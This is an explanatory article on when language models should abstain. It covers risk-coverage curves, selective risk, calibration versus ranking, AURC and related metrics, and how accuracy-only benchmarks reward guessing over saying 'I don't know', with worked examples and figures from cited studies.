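# When AI Systems Should Say "I Don't Know": Risk-Coverage Trade-offs and the Scoring of Abstention

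## What it means for a system to abstain, and what can be measured

A question-answering system abstains when it gives no answer because it lacks the knowledge or evidence for one, most plainly by saying "I don't know." Abstention has become more pressing with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from large amounts of text to write their own. These models sometimes produce hallucinations, false statements that read as fluently as true ones. A system can produce fewer of them by declining the questions it is least sure of, but it then gives fewer answers, and some of those it withholds would have been right.

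An evaluator can measure how many errors abstaining prevents for each correct answer lost. Whether that trade is worthwhile also depends on how bad an error is for the person asking, which the evaluator has to decide.

### Three outcomes, two numbers

One question in SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of 4,326 short factual questions, asks in which years the Mexican general Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. As with every question on the test, a model can give a right answer, a wrong answer or no answer. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested two OpenAI models from 2025 on all the questions and found that they differed mainly in how often they gave no answer.

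| Share | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Coverage | 36.8% | 97.4% |
| Selective risk | 56.5% | 78.9% |

The last two rows follow from the first three. Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, rightly or wrongly. Selective risk is the share of wrong answers among the questions answered. For N questions with C correct answers and E errors, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, write them as:

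coverage = (C + E) / N

selective risk = E / (C + E)

If a system answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, answers 20 incorrectly and abstains on the other 20, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 25% (20 errors in 80 answers). Some published error rates use the number of questions answered as the denominator, and others use all questions, which would give 20% here, so the denominator needs checking. A system that abstains on every question has zero coverage, and its selective risk is undefined because the formula would divide by zero.

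Neither the share of questions answered nor the accuracy on those questions is enough alone. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first model answers 0.05% of all questions wrongly and 4.95% correctly, while the second answers 8% wrongly and 72% correctly. Ranking the two by a single score requires deciding how an abstention compares with a right or wrong answer. Accuracy over all questions counts an abstention the same as an error, the share of wrong answers counts it the same as a correct answer, and accuracy minus the share of wrong answers puts it halfway between. The second model may also judge its own answers just as well as the first, and might reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the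 5% of questions it was most confident about.

Zhang and colleagues point out that a system can lower the share of questions it answers wrongly by withholding answers at random, without improving any of its decisions. Random withholding doesn't change selective risk on average, because it removes right and wrong answers in proportion.

GPT-5-mini does better than declining questions at random. When Kalai and colleagues instructed it to make its best guess, it answered 98.5% of the questions and got 21.8% of the total right and 76.7% wrong, a selective risk of 78%. Without the instruction, it declined most of the questions and its selective risk fell to 57%, so more than half of the answers it gave were still wrong. Right answers fell by about 6 percentage points and wrong answers by about 56, so it avoided nearly ten wrong answers for each right answer it lost. Declining at random would have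 avoided three and a half. The comparison is rough, since the instruction may have changed the answers as well as their number.

If one system has a lower risk than another at the same coverage, it either produces more right answers to begin with or is better at picking which answers to withhold. Zhang and colleagues call these answering ability and distinguishing ability. A lot of confusion about abstention comes from attributing gains to distinguishing ability when they are due to answering ability.

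### Confidence scores and operating points

Many systems decide whether to give an answer by using a confidence score, a number they attach to that answer. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, state the general rule: the system returns its answer if the score reaches a threshold, and abstains otherwise. If an answer scores 0.82, the system gives it at a threshold of 0.75 but abstains at 0.9. The score can come from the probabilities that the model assigns to its own words, from how well several tries at the same question agree, or from asking the model whether its answer is true. Any number that tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones can serve as the score, even if it isn't a probability.

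Each threshold gives one pair of coverage and selective risk, and the pair at which a system runs is its operating point. In the table, GPT-5-mini's operating point is 37% coverage at 57% risk. Varying the threshold traces the risk-coverage curve, which some researchers summarize as the area under it. A model that decides internally whether to abstain has no external threshold to vary, so it typically has only one point.

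A point on the curve is commonly reported either by fixing the coverage and giving the risk or by fixing a tolerable risk and giving the coverage. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) does the former for scientific reasoning, at 80% and 90% coverage. The choice can make the same improvement look modest or large. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tests Qwen-7B, a small open model, on a set of science questions, first with a score based on the likelihood of the answer's wording and then with a score from the model's check of its own answer. At 80% coverage, the better score lowered the error rate from 37% to 27%, a useful but modest gain. At a tolerated error rate of 10%, it raised coverage from under 1% of the questions to 46%. An operator who can accept four errors in ten could therefore run the system at 80% coverage with either score, but one who can accept only one in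 ten would need the better score to answer more than a tiny fraction of the questions.

### Calibrated, and still unable to sort

A confidence score is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 140 of 200 answers given with 70% confidence are right. The standard comparison, which Kalai and colleagues take from the statistician A. P. Dawid, is with a weather forecaster. It should rain on about 70% of the days for which the forecast gave a 70% chance of rain.

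A perfectly calibrated system may still be unable to tell which questions it should abstain on. Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions, gives every answer 60% confidence, and is right on 600. It is perfectly calibrated, but since every answer has the same score, the scores can't help separate the 400 wrong answers from the right ones. With a threshold of 60% or lower, the system answers everything at a selective risk of 40%, and with any higher threshold it answers nothing. The only way to answer some of the questions is to drop the others at random, which leaves the expected risk at 40%.

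A second system also gets 600 of the 1,000 right, but it gives 500 answers 95% confidence and the other 500 answers 25%. It is right on 475 of the first group and 125 of the second, so it is also perfectly calibrated. A confidence threshold of 50% gives it 50% coverage at a selective risk of 5%. Only the second system can usefully abstain, even though both have the same accuracy and calibration.

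The two systems differ in how well their scores rank right answers above wrong ones. A common measure of this, which Terven and colleagues use, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as one half. It is usually called the area under the ROC curve, which is a different curve from the risk-coverage curve. Its value is 0.5 for the first system, the same as for random guessing, and 0.86 for the second.

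The reverse failure, good ranking with poor calibration, is milder. If the second system reported 99% and 80% instead of 95% and 25%, it would be badly overconfident, but a threshold of 90% would still select the same 500 good answers. However, an operator who took the reported numbers at face value and wanted only answers with more than a 75% chance of being right would set the threshold at 75% and release everything. Ranking determines which operating points are available, and calibration lets an operator use the reported probabilities to choose among them. An evaluator needs to check both, because fixing one may not fix the other. For example, rescaling the scores to match the observed frequencies without changing their order leaves the ranking unchanged.

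Kalai and colleagues use extreme cases to explain why calibration error cannot substitute for a count of hallucinations. A model that attaches 0% confidence to every answer has no calibration error if all its answers are wrong, and the largest possible calibration error if they are all right.

### What counts as abstaining

Replies do not always fit neatly into three categories, and papers use the term "abstention" differently. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey, defines it broadly as declining to answer and gives three grounds: the question cannot be answered, the model is not confident enough, or an answer would conflict with human values such as safety or privacy.

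The last of these is better treated separately, as refusal. A chatbot that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent may have the information, but its operator's policy prevents it from answering. Changing its confidence threshold would not change that reply. If a system declines 10 questions in 100, six for lack of knowledge and four because of policy, its coverage is 90%, but only the six are evidence of how well it estimates whether its answers are correct.

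Hedged answers are harder to classify. "I would guess 1912" names a year, so a three-outcome grader will normally mark it right or wrong and ignore the hedge. Wen and colleagues use the term "partial abstention" for a reply that disclaims an answer and then gives one anyway. Forcing such replies into a single category loses information, because a reader who sees "I would guess" may check the answer. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their own three-way scheme is deliberately simple and that tests should handle wording that expresses degrees of confidence.

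A system can also ask for clarification instead of answering. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, and each invented a different wrong expansion. Replying "I don't know" or asking "In what field?" would have been better. A clarifying question postpones the answer, and the system may still answer correctly on the next turn. A test that allows only one turn can't distinguish a clarifying question from an abstention, so it undervalues the question.

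The reason for a genuine abstention matters. Sometimes an answer exists but the model does not have it, as with the birthday of someone mentioned in the training text only in one obituary. Sometimes the question has no answer because it rests on a false premise or omits information needed to decide it. For example, one question in BBQ, a test of social bias, describes two people of different religions fleeing a bombing and asks who likely planted the bomb. The answer key lists "unknown" as correct, so abstaining is the right answer. Abstaining on the birthday question gives up a point that a better-informed system could have earned.

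Web search or a larger model may supply the missing birthday, but neither can answer a question that has no answer. If 20 questions in 100 have no answer, a perfect system has a coverage of 80%, and raising it further can only add errors. Wen and colleagues note that whether a question is answerable is difficult to capture through the model's confidence, and a model can assign high confidence to its reply to a question that makes no sense.

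### From cheque readers to chatbots

The idea dates back to at least 1957, when C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, worked on machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on cheques and other business documents. Worn or smudged printing produced signals that matched no character exactly, so Chow let the machine reject a character instead of reading it. The design gave each outcome a penalty, highest for a misreading, lower for a rejection and lowest for a correct reading. Penalties could also differ between misreadings, since a four read as an asterisk may do less harm than a four read as a nine. In a second paper, from 1970, Chow explained that rejected characters go to a second scan or a human inspector, and that the machine also rejects some characters it would have read correctly, a drawback every later method shares. Both papers are reprinted in *Machine Recognition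 of Patterns* (1977). Chow counted errors as a share of all characters, so comparing those figures with modern selective risk requires dividing them by the share of characters accepted.

Later work renamed the reject option several times. *Precision and Recall Reject Curves for Classification* (2023) lists "selective classification" and "abstention" among the newer terms, and *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) credits "selective classifier" to Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener in 2010. The broader term is selective prediction. Researchers then applied the method to deep neural networks, to question answering around 2020, and to language tasks more generally in 2021, as Terven and colleagues and *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) both outline. The problem is harder for language models than it was for Chow's machine, which chose among a short list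 of known characters whose probabilities the theory took as given. A language model can word an answer in countless ways, and researchers must first build a confidence score and then test how well it works.

### What an evaluator has to settle

Anyone judging such a system, or someone else's evaluation of it, faces several questions that build on one another. How does selective risk change over the range of coverage at which the system could run? Does the test reward guessing, and if so, what penalty for errors would make an honest "I don't know" the better answer? How should a grader score hedges and partial answers, and what do published scores mean given that scoring? Does the model follow a scoring rule stated in the question, and can training teach it to? An answer engine retrieves web pages or documents and composes a direct answer from them. Someone must also choose its threshold for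 answering, possibly under commercial pressure to answer everything. The last question is how often the engines now in public use decline to answer, and why.

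## Drawing and reading a risk-coverage curve

To find out how selective risk changes with coverage, an evaluator needs questions with known answers, along with the system's answer to each question and its confidence score. The system has to answer even the questions it would normally decline, so that the evaluator can grade them all. The evaluator grades the answers, sorts them from highest to lowest confidence, and then lowers the confidence threshold to let through one more answer at a time. After each step, the evaluator plots the share of wrong answers among those let through against the share of all answers let through.

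Suppose a system answers ten questions. Ranked from most to least confident, its answers are right, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, wrong and wrong. The last column of the table gives the risk if the confidence scores had ranked every right answer above every wrong one.

| Coverage | Answer added | Errors so far | Selective risk | Risk with perfect ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
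| 10% | right | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | right | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 30% | right | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 40% | wrong | 1 | 25.0% | 0% |
| 50% | right | 1 | 20.0% | 0% |
| 60% | right | 1 | 16.7% | 0% |
| 70% | wrong | 2 | 28.6% | 14.3% |
| 80% | right | 2 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 90% | wrong | 3 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 100% | wrong | 4 | 40.0% | 40.0% |

The right-hand end of the curve is the error rate when the system answers everything, here 40%, and no confidence score can change it. With a useful score, the curve falls as coverage shrinks, though unevenly, because each wrong answer included raises the risk and each right one lowers it. If the scores had nothing to do with correctness, the curve would hover around 40% at every coverage level.

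An operator with a limit on errors can read off the coverage at a target risk, which is the largest coverage at which selective risk is within the limit. It is 60% for a limit of 20% and 80% for a limit of 25%. The curve first exceeds the 20% limit at the fourth answer and then falls back within it, so an evaluator who stopped at the first breach would report 30% instead of 60%. An operator who has to answer a given share of questions needs the risk at a fixed coverage, which is 20% at half coverage and 25% at 80%. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* treats these as two formal problems and proves that they have the same kind of solution, which is to accept questions in order of increasing chance of error, up to a cut-off. The same confidence score is therefore ideal for both operators, who differ only in their choice of cut-off.

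Zhou and colleagues credit the curve to Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener, whose 2010 paper *On the Foundations of Noise-Free Selective Classification* studied the special case in which a system can avoid all errors on the questions it accepts. Later researchers applied the curve to systems that always make some errors, as every language model does.

### Where the scores come from

A language model writes its answer in small pieces of text called tokens and assigns a probability to each, so the simplest score is the probability of the answer's tokens, either in total or averaged over its length. An evaluator can also ask the model about its answer. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) shows a model the question and its own answer, then asks for a confidence from 0 to 100. Another version asks whether the answer is true or false and uses the probability the model assigns to "true" as the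 score, which researchers call P(True).

The remaining common method is to ask the model the same question several times and check how much the answers agree. Semantic entropy, a popular version, groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups. If every answer means the same thing, the entropy is zero and the model counts as fully confident.

Access to the model limits which scoring methods an evaluator can use. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 methods, of which 16 need token probabilities or other internal states of the model. An outsider evaluating a chatbot that returns only text cannot use those 16.

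None of these methods is reliably the best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists earlier comparisons that each favored a different method (stated confidence, token probabilities or agreement), and finds that the best method can change with how one measures, even for the same answers. It also changes with the model. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) compares semantic entropy with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict from a model's internal states whether its answer would be right. The paper measures how often each score ranked a right answer above a wrong one on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Semantic entropy did better for Llama 3.2 3B (0.88 against 0.81), the probe did better for Qwen3 4B (0.89 against 0.84), and the two tied for Gemma 3 4B.

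How well a confidence measure works also depends on the type of question. The self-check that raised Qwen-7B's coverage so much on science questions did less well on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. At 80% coverage on that test, *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* reports an error rate of 39.5% for the self-check and 37.5% for the total probability of the answer's tokens, which requires no extra computation. A model that has learned a misconception will tend to judge it correct when asked to check.

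Stated confidence is often far too high. In *BAS*, Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, to answer SimpleQA questions and state their confidence. The calibration error, roughly the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, ranged from 49 to 84 percentage points. On a different set of questions, *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found much smaller gaps for some newer models, such as 7 points for Claude Opus 4.6, though the gap for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was 34 points. A risk-coverage curve does not show these gaps, because it depends only on the order of the confidence scores.

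### One number for the whole curve

Comparing many systems at many coverages soon becomes unwieldy, so researchers often reduce the curve to the area under it, or AURC. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, define it as the mean of the selective risks at all the thresholds:

AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n

Here Rₖ is the selective risk when the system gives its k most confident answers. In the example, the ten risks add up to 1.886, so AURC is 0.189. A lower AURC is better. One can think of it as the system's expected error rate when an operator picks a coverage level at random, with every level equally likely.

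By itself, 0.189 is hard to interpret. If the ten answers were in random order, any group of them would have an expected error rate of 40%, so the expected AURC would be 0.4. Perfect ordering gives 0.113. It doesn't give zero, because once the six right answers are in, only wrong ones remain. Geifman and colleagues subtract this unavoidable part and call the rest the excess AURC, here 0.189 − 0.113 = 0.076. For a large test with overall error rate r, they approximate the AURC of perfect ordering as:

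r + (1 − r) × ln(1 − r)

For an image classifier that was wrong on 29% of 10,000 pictures, the formula and the exact sum both give 0.048. The formula is less accurate with only ten answers, giving 0.094 when the exact sum is 0.113.

*How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) divides the excess by the gap between random and perfect ordering, so zero means perfect ordering and one means random. The example comes to 0.076 / 0.287, or 0.26, so its confidence scores close about three quarters of the gap.

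Random and perfect ordering are also useful reference points for published AURCs. Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, fine-tuned a small language model to read reports of medical trials and classify whether a treatment significantly raised an outcome, lowered it or made no significant difference. The model was wrong on 7.3% of 1,218 test questions. Its AURC was 0.0128, an excess of 0.0100 over the roughly 0.003 that perfect ordering would have given. Random ordering would have given about 0.073, so the confidence scores achieved roughly 86% of the possible reduction from random to perfect ordering.

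At 80% coverage, the model's error rate fell to 2.6%. Withholding the 244 least confident answers removed about 64 of the 89 errors, along with about 180 right answers. That is nearly three right answers lost for each error avoided, compared with almost thirteen if answers were withheld at random. GPT-5-mini lost far fewer right answers per error avoided on SimpleQA, but mainly because most of its answers were wrong to begin with. The more accurate a system is, the more right answers it loses for each error it avoids.

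Authors compute the area in different ways, so their values are hard to compare directly. Some join the points with straight lines and take the area beneath, which gives 0.169 for the ten answers because that area starts at 10% coverage. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) divides such an area by the width of the coverage range, which would give 0.187. These differences nearly disappear on a test of several thousand questions. Some authors plot accuracy instead of risk, so higher is better.

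### How much a confident error should count

An error near the top of the ranking raises every selective risk from that point on, and it raises the first few most because they are averaged over few answers. In the example, the wrong answer in fourth place contributes 0.110 of the total AURC of 0.189, more than the other three errors together. The wrong answer in last place contributes 0.010. If the most confident answer had been wrong, that error would have contributed 0.293.

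Zhou and colleagues show that, on a large test, AURC is the average error with each answer weighted by −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of answers with equal or lower confidence. The weights average 1. An error in the middle of the confidence ranking has a weight of 0.69, and one at the edge of the top 1% has a weight of 4.6. Because AURC is a weighted average of errors, they can also use it as a training objective.

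Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, consider these weights excessive. Selective risk is useful to someone who has received an answer and wants to know the chance that it is wrong. In their view, it should not be averaged over thresholds, because it leaves out the questions the system declined. They propose counting wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those declined, and call the area under the resulting curve AUGRC, for "generalized risk." For the ten answers, the shares are 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, with a mean of 0.14. The error in fourth place now contributes 0.07, half of the total.

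AUGRC also has a simple link to accuracy (a) and to the probability that a right answer outranks a wrong one (AUROC):

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + ½ × (1 − a)²

In the example, the right answer has higher confidence than the wrong one in 20 of 24 pairs, so the formula gives 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12. This result is below 0.14 because the formula describes a smooth curve that starts at zero coverage, and the difference disappears on large tests. The formula gives half the probability that, of two answers drawn at random, either both are wrong or only one is wrong and it has the higher confidence.

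The choice between the two measures can change which system ranks higher. Suppose system A gets six of ten questions right. Its most confident answer is wrong, and its other three errors are its least confident answers. System B gets five right, and its answers, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right, wrong, wrong, right, right, wrong, wrong.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
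| Accuracy | 60% | 50% |
| Chance that a right answer outranks a wrong one | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.358 | 0.323 |
| AUGRC, by averaging (lower is better) | 0.16 | 0.22 |

System A is more accurate and ranks its answers better by confidence, but B has the better AURC. B's advantage comes entirely from the first two points of the curve. From 30% coverage onward, A's risk is never higher than B's.

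Traub and colleagues found the same reversal in real data. On a standard set of small photographs, the method with lower accuracy and poorer ranking got the better AURC, because the other method had made four of its 446 errors at very high confidence. The photographs behind such errors were ambiguous or mislabeled. On five of six data sets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three of 13 confidence methods.

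Some operators, however, care most about the top of the ranking. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) keeps excess AURC as its main measure for that reason, and reports that the two measures rank its methods similarly, with a correlation of 0.91. An error among the most confident answers matters a great deal to someone who plans to release only the top tenth, but someone who plans to run at 80% coverage has little reason to let it dominate the score. Traub and colleagues suggest computing the area only over the range of coverage in which the system might run, which seems better whenever that range is known.

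Neither measure accounts for how much harm an error does. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems with errors at the same ranks have the same AURC, even if one is confidently wrong about a serious matter and the other about a trivial one.

### Comparing systems of unequal accuracy

Suppose the system in the ten-answer example gets its eighth answer wrong instead of right, and nothing else changes. Its risk is then the same or higher at every coverage, and AURC rises from 0.189 to 0.222. But the excess AURC improves from 0.076 to 0.045, its normalized version improves from 0.26 to 0.14, and the chance that a right answer outranks a wrong one rises from 0.83 to 0.92. These three measures improve because a right answer with a low score has become a wrong answer with a low score, which makes the system's ordering look better.

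In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019) deliberately worsened the results of an image classifier with 95.3% accuracy by relabeling its 300 least confident right answers, out of 10,000 predictions, as wrong. Accuracy fell to 92.3%, while the ranking measure rose from 93.7% to 98.1%. Only AURC moved in the right direction, worsening by more than a third. Ding and colleagues warn that reporting ranking measures alone gives researchers a reason to make their models less accurate.

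Ranking measures are still useful for comparing confidence scores on one fixed set of answers, since accuracy is then the same for all of them. To choose between systems, an evaluator needs a measure that includes accuracy, such as AURC or AUGRC. The risk at the coverage the system will have is even better. A paper that claims better abstention based on excess AURC should also show that accuracy did not fall.

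### Ties

The usual formula assumes that no two answers have the same score, as *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) notes. Language models often give several answers the same score, particularly when they state their confidence in round numbers. Suppose the system in the example had stated 90% for its first six answers and 60% for the other four. A threshold could then produce only two operating points, 60% coverage at 16.7% risk and full coverage at 40% risk. To run at 80% coverage, the operator would have to pick two of the last four answers at random.

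A computer program that sorts the answers will still put tied ones in some order, and the area depends on which. If it happens to list right answers first within each tie, AURC is 0.129. If it lists wrong answers first, AURC is 0.396, about as bad as random ordering. The fair value is the average over all possible orders. *ShiftGuard* (2026) and *Role Support in Knowledge-Graph Error Ranking* (2025) both give the formula. If t answers with a errors come before a tied group of g answers with b errors, the expected risk after taking j answers from the group is:

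(a + j × b/g) / (t + j)

For the example, this gives an AURC of 0.232. An evaluator who sees an AURC for stated confidence but isn't told how ties were handled can't tell how much of it is due to the arbitrary order in which tied answers were sorted.

Ties also arise when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Phillips and colleagues found that semantic entropy was at or near zero for a large share of Qwen's answers on TriviaQA. These included both right answers and hallucinations, which no threshold on that score can separate. For Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, the curves for entropy-based scores never fell to a risk of 15% except at trivial coverage. An operator who needed a risk that low would have to find another score. Adding the trained probe did lower the minimum risk.

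### Few answers at the low end

The left end of the curve, where the risk looks lowest, is based on the fewest answers. On a 300-question test, 10% coverage is only 30 answers. Even if all 30 are right, the true error rate could be almost 10% at the usual 95% confidence level. Another sample of questions could easily produce two or three errors, which would make the left end of the curve much higher.

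Coverage at a strict target risk is affected most, because the evaluator picks the best point on the curve that meets the limit, and that point may meet it only by chance. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) measured this effect by choosing thresholds first on the same data as the reported results and then on separate data. With separate data, one model's coverage at a 5% risk limit fell from 12% to 2%. Another model's coverage rose from 13% to 17%, but its risk then exceeded the limit.

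An evaluator should therefore choose the threshold on one set of questions and report coverage and risk on another, with intervals for both. In *When should we trust the annotation?*, Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026) point out that the risk on new questions can still exceed the target, and they use a procedure that keeps it within the target with a stated probability.

### Curves that cross, and curves that slope the wrong way

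If one system's curve lies below another's at every coverage, any operator should prefer the system with the lower curve. But the curves often cross. *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models* (2026) evaluates a new uncertainty score. On two of the paper's tests, the score had the lowest risk at 50% to 60% coverage but lost its lead to simpler scores near full coverage. It had the best AURC on both tests, but that would not help an operator who wanted to answer 95% of questions.

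A good area can also hide a stretch where abstaining does harm. *Knowing When Not to Answer* concludes that abstention greatly reduces error on both of its sets of scientific questions. Its own table is less favorable for PubMedQA, which asks yes, no or maybe questions about medical abstracts:

| Model | Risk at full coverage | Risk at 90% | Risk at 80% | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-large | 44.0% | 45.1% | 46.3% | 0.389 |
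| GPT-4o-mini | 51.5% | 54.2% | 56.0% | 0.411 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.0% | 63.3% | 61.9% | 0.429 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0% | 67.5% | 65.6% | 0.464 |

The other two models follow the same pattern. For all six, declining the tenth or fifth of questions the model was least confident about raised the error rate among the remaining answers. The GPT-4o-mini figures imply that only about a third of the answers withheld at 80% coverage were wrong, compared with more than half of those given. Each AURC is below the error rate at full coverage, so the confidence scores must help at lower coverages, but an operator who wanted to answer most questions would do better without a threshold. Abstaining did help on the other test, SciFact, where GPT-5.2's risk fell from 60.5% at full coverage to 50.6% at 80% coverage.

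The most varied set of curves comes from *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (Cacioli, 2026), which tested 20 models on the same 524 items. After each answer, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet on it, which gives four levels of confidence. For most models, risk fell as coverage was reduced. Claude Sonnet 4.6's risk fell from 7.3% at full coverage to 1.3% at 30%, and GPT-5.4's fell from 7.6% to 3.2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more accurate than either, with a risk of 5.7%, but its curve was flat. It kept 97% of its answers, and those it withdrew were right just as often as those it kept, so a threshold on this score would have reduced coverage without reducing risk.

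DeepSeek-R1's risk rose as coverage fell, from 14.7% when it answered everything to 44.9% at 30% coverage and 88.7% at 10%. It withdrew most of its answers, and 98.6% of the withdrawn answers were right. Cacioli classes its confidence as invalid, and a system that relied on it would have shown users mainly errors. But a score that is almost perfectly backwards is nearly as informative as one that is almost perfectly correct, because an operator could reverse it. The model probably misinterpreted the question, or its replies were recorded wrongly. These curves come from one set of items and one way of asking, and with only four levels of confidence, a cut at 30% or 10% coverage will usually fall inside a large group of tied answers. The rises and falls are therefore more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

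### Chatbots with no score

A chatbot that decides when to say "I don't know" has a single operating point rather than a curve, because the evaluator has no answers to grade for the questions it declined and no confidence scores for ranking the answers it gave. An evaluator can still compare it with another system at the same coverage. If the other system's curve passes below the chatbot's point, that system makes fewer errors while answering as many questions.

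An instruction can sometimes produce a second point on a model's risk-coverage curve. GPT-5-mini has a much lower published error rate on SimpleQA than o4-mini, but when Kalai and colleagues told it to give its best guess, its coverage and risk were almost the same as o4-mini's. The difference in published error rates came from the models' different thresholds for abstaining.

To get a full curve, the evaluator can tell the chatbot to answer every question and state its confidence each time. The curve then describes the chatbot under that instruction, which may change its answers. It also may not pass through the chatbot's usual operating point, because the chatbot's stated confidence may have little to do with what makes it decline. An evaluator who wants to judge the product people use should plot that point alongside the curve.

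## Checking whether a test rewards guessing

Most tests of language models rank them by accuracy, which scores both abstentions and errors as zero. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this scoring is a main reason why chatbots still invent answers. Three of the four researchers were then at OpenAI and one was at Georgia Tech. They posted the preprint in September 2025, and *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026. The SimpleQA figures used so far come from the revised version.

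Scoring by accuracy favors guessing as a matter of arithmetic, which anyone can check for a given test. There is much less evidence that accuracy scores have led developers to build models that guess.

### Why a guess cannot lose

Suppose a test gives each reply either 1 point or 0. Every abstention gets 0, and at least one possible reply gets 1, though the test-taker may not know which. The proof that abstaining is never the best choice takes five steps:

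1. Whatever the test-taker believes about the question, those beliefs give each possible reply some probability of earning the point.
2. These probabilities add up to at least 1, because some reply is certain to earn the point.
3. The number of possible replies is finite, so the probabilities cannot all be zero. At least one reply has a probability p above zero.
4. That reply is not an abstention, since abstentions never earn the point.
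5. Its expected score is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, while the expected score of abstaining is 0. Giving the reply is therefore better.

The beliefs can be well calibrated or absurd, and p can be tiny. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the preprint, uses a stranger's birthday as an example. Any date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing on 10,000 such questions earns about 27 points, while abstaining earns none.

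Multiple-choice tests reward guessing more than open-ended tests do. If a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions and abstains on the rest, its accuracy is 60%. If it picks at random on the other 40, it gets about ten of them right, and its accuracy rises to about 70%. Its selective risk also rises, from zero to about 30%, but this doesn't affect a ranking based on accuracy alone.

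Kalai and colleagues point out that a test that rewards guessing will still do so when the model has a search engine, whenever the search fails to turn up a confident answer.

The proof assumes that the test-taker wants the highest expected score. It also doesn't cover questions for which "unknown" is the correct reply, such as those in BBQ, or tests that deduct points for errors. With such deductions, guessing raises the expected score only if the guess is likely enough to be right.

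### A penalty of a twelfth of a point

The two OpenAI models compared earlier show how little it takes to change a ranking. Accuracy on SimpleQA puts o4-mini first, although it made far more errors. If each error costs L points, the shares of right and wrong answers in the earlier table give these scores per 100 questions:

GPT-5-mini: 16.0 − 20.8 × L

o4-mini: 20.6 − 76.8 × L

The scores are equal when 56.0 × L = 4.6, which gives L ≈ 0.082. Any larger penalty puts GPT-5-mini ahead. With a penalty of 0.1 points per error, for example, GPT-5-mini scores 13.9 and o4-mini scores 12.9. So o4-mini is the better model only for someone who would accept more than twelve extra errors for each extra right answer.

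When Kalai and colleagues told both models to guess, o4-mini lost its accuracy lead, scoring 20.2%, slightly behind GPT-5-mini. The lead therefore does not show that o4-mini knows more.

OpenAI's blog post gives different figures for the same comparison, taken from the document released with GPT-5. The GPT-5 model has 22% right, 26% wrong and 52% unanswered, and o4-mini has 24%, 75% and 1%. With these figures, the GPT-5 model scores higher than o4-mini once the penalty per error exceeds 2/49, or about 0.04 points. The *Nature* figures come from a separate run of the test done for that paper. Mixing the two sets would give a wrong break-even point, though either set alone leads to the same conclusion.

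### Ten influential benchmarks

To find out how common this kind of scoring is, Kalai and colleagues examined four leaderboards in June 2025. Two of them combine existing tests. Stanford's HELM Capabilities uses five and the Open LLM Leaderboard used six, but they share three, so there are eight different tests between them. The other two, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, each rank models on a single test of their own. Kalai and colleagues also found many of the same tests in the results Google and OpenAI publish for their own models. Their preprint describes how all ten leaderboard tests treat "I don't know."

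| Benchmark | Task | Scoring | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | Multiple choice | None |
| MMLU-Pro | Many academic subjects | Multiple choice | None |
| IFEval | Following detailed instructions | Program checks each instruction | None |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad mathematics | Match with reference answer | None |
| WildBench | Requests from real users | Language model gives 1 to 10 | Partial |
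| BBH | 23 difficult reasoning tasks | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
| MATH (level 5) | Competition mathematics | Match with reference answer | None |
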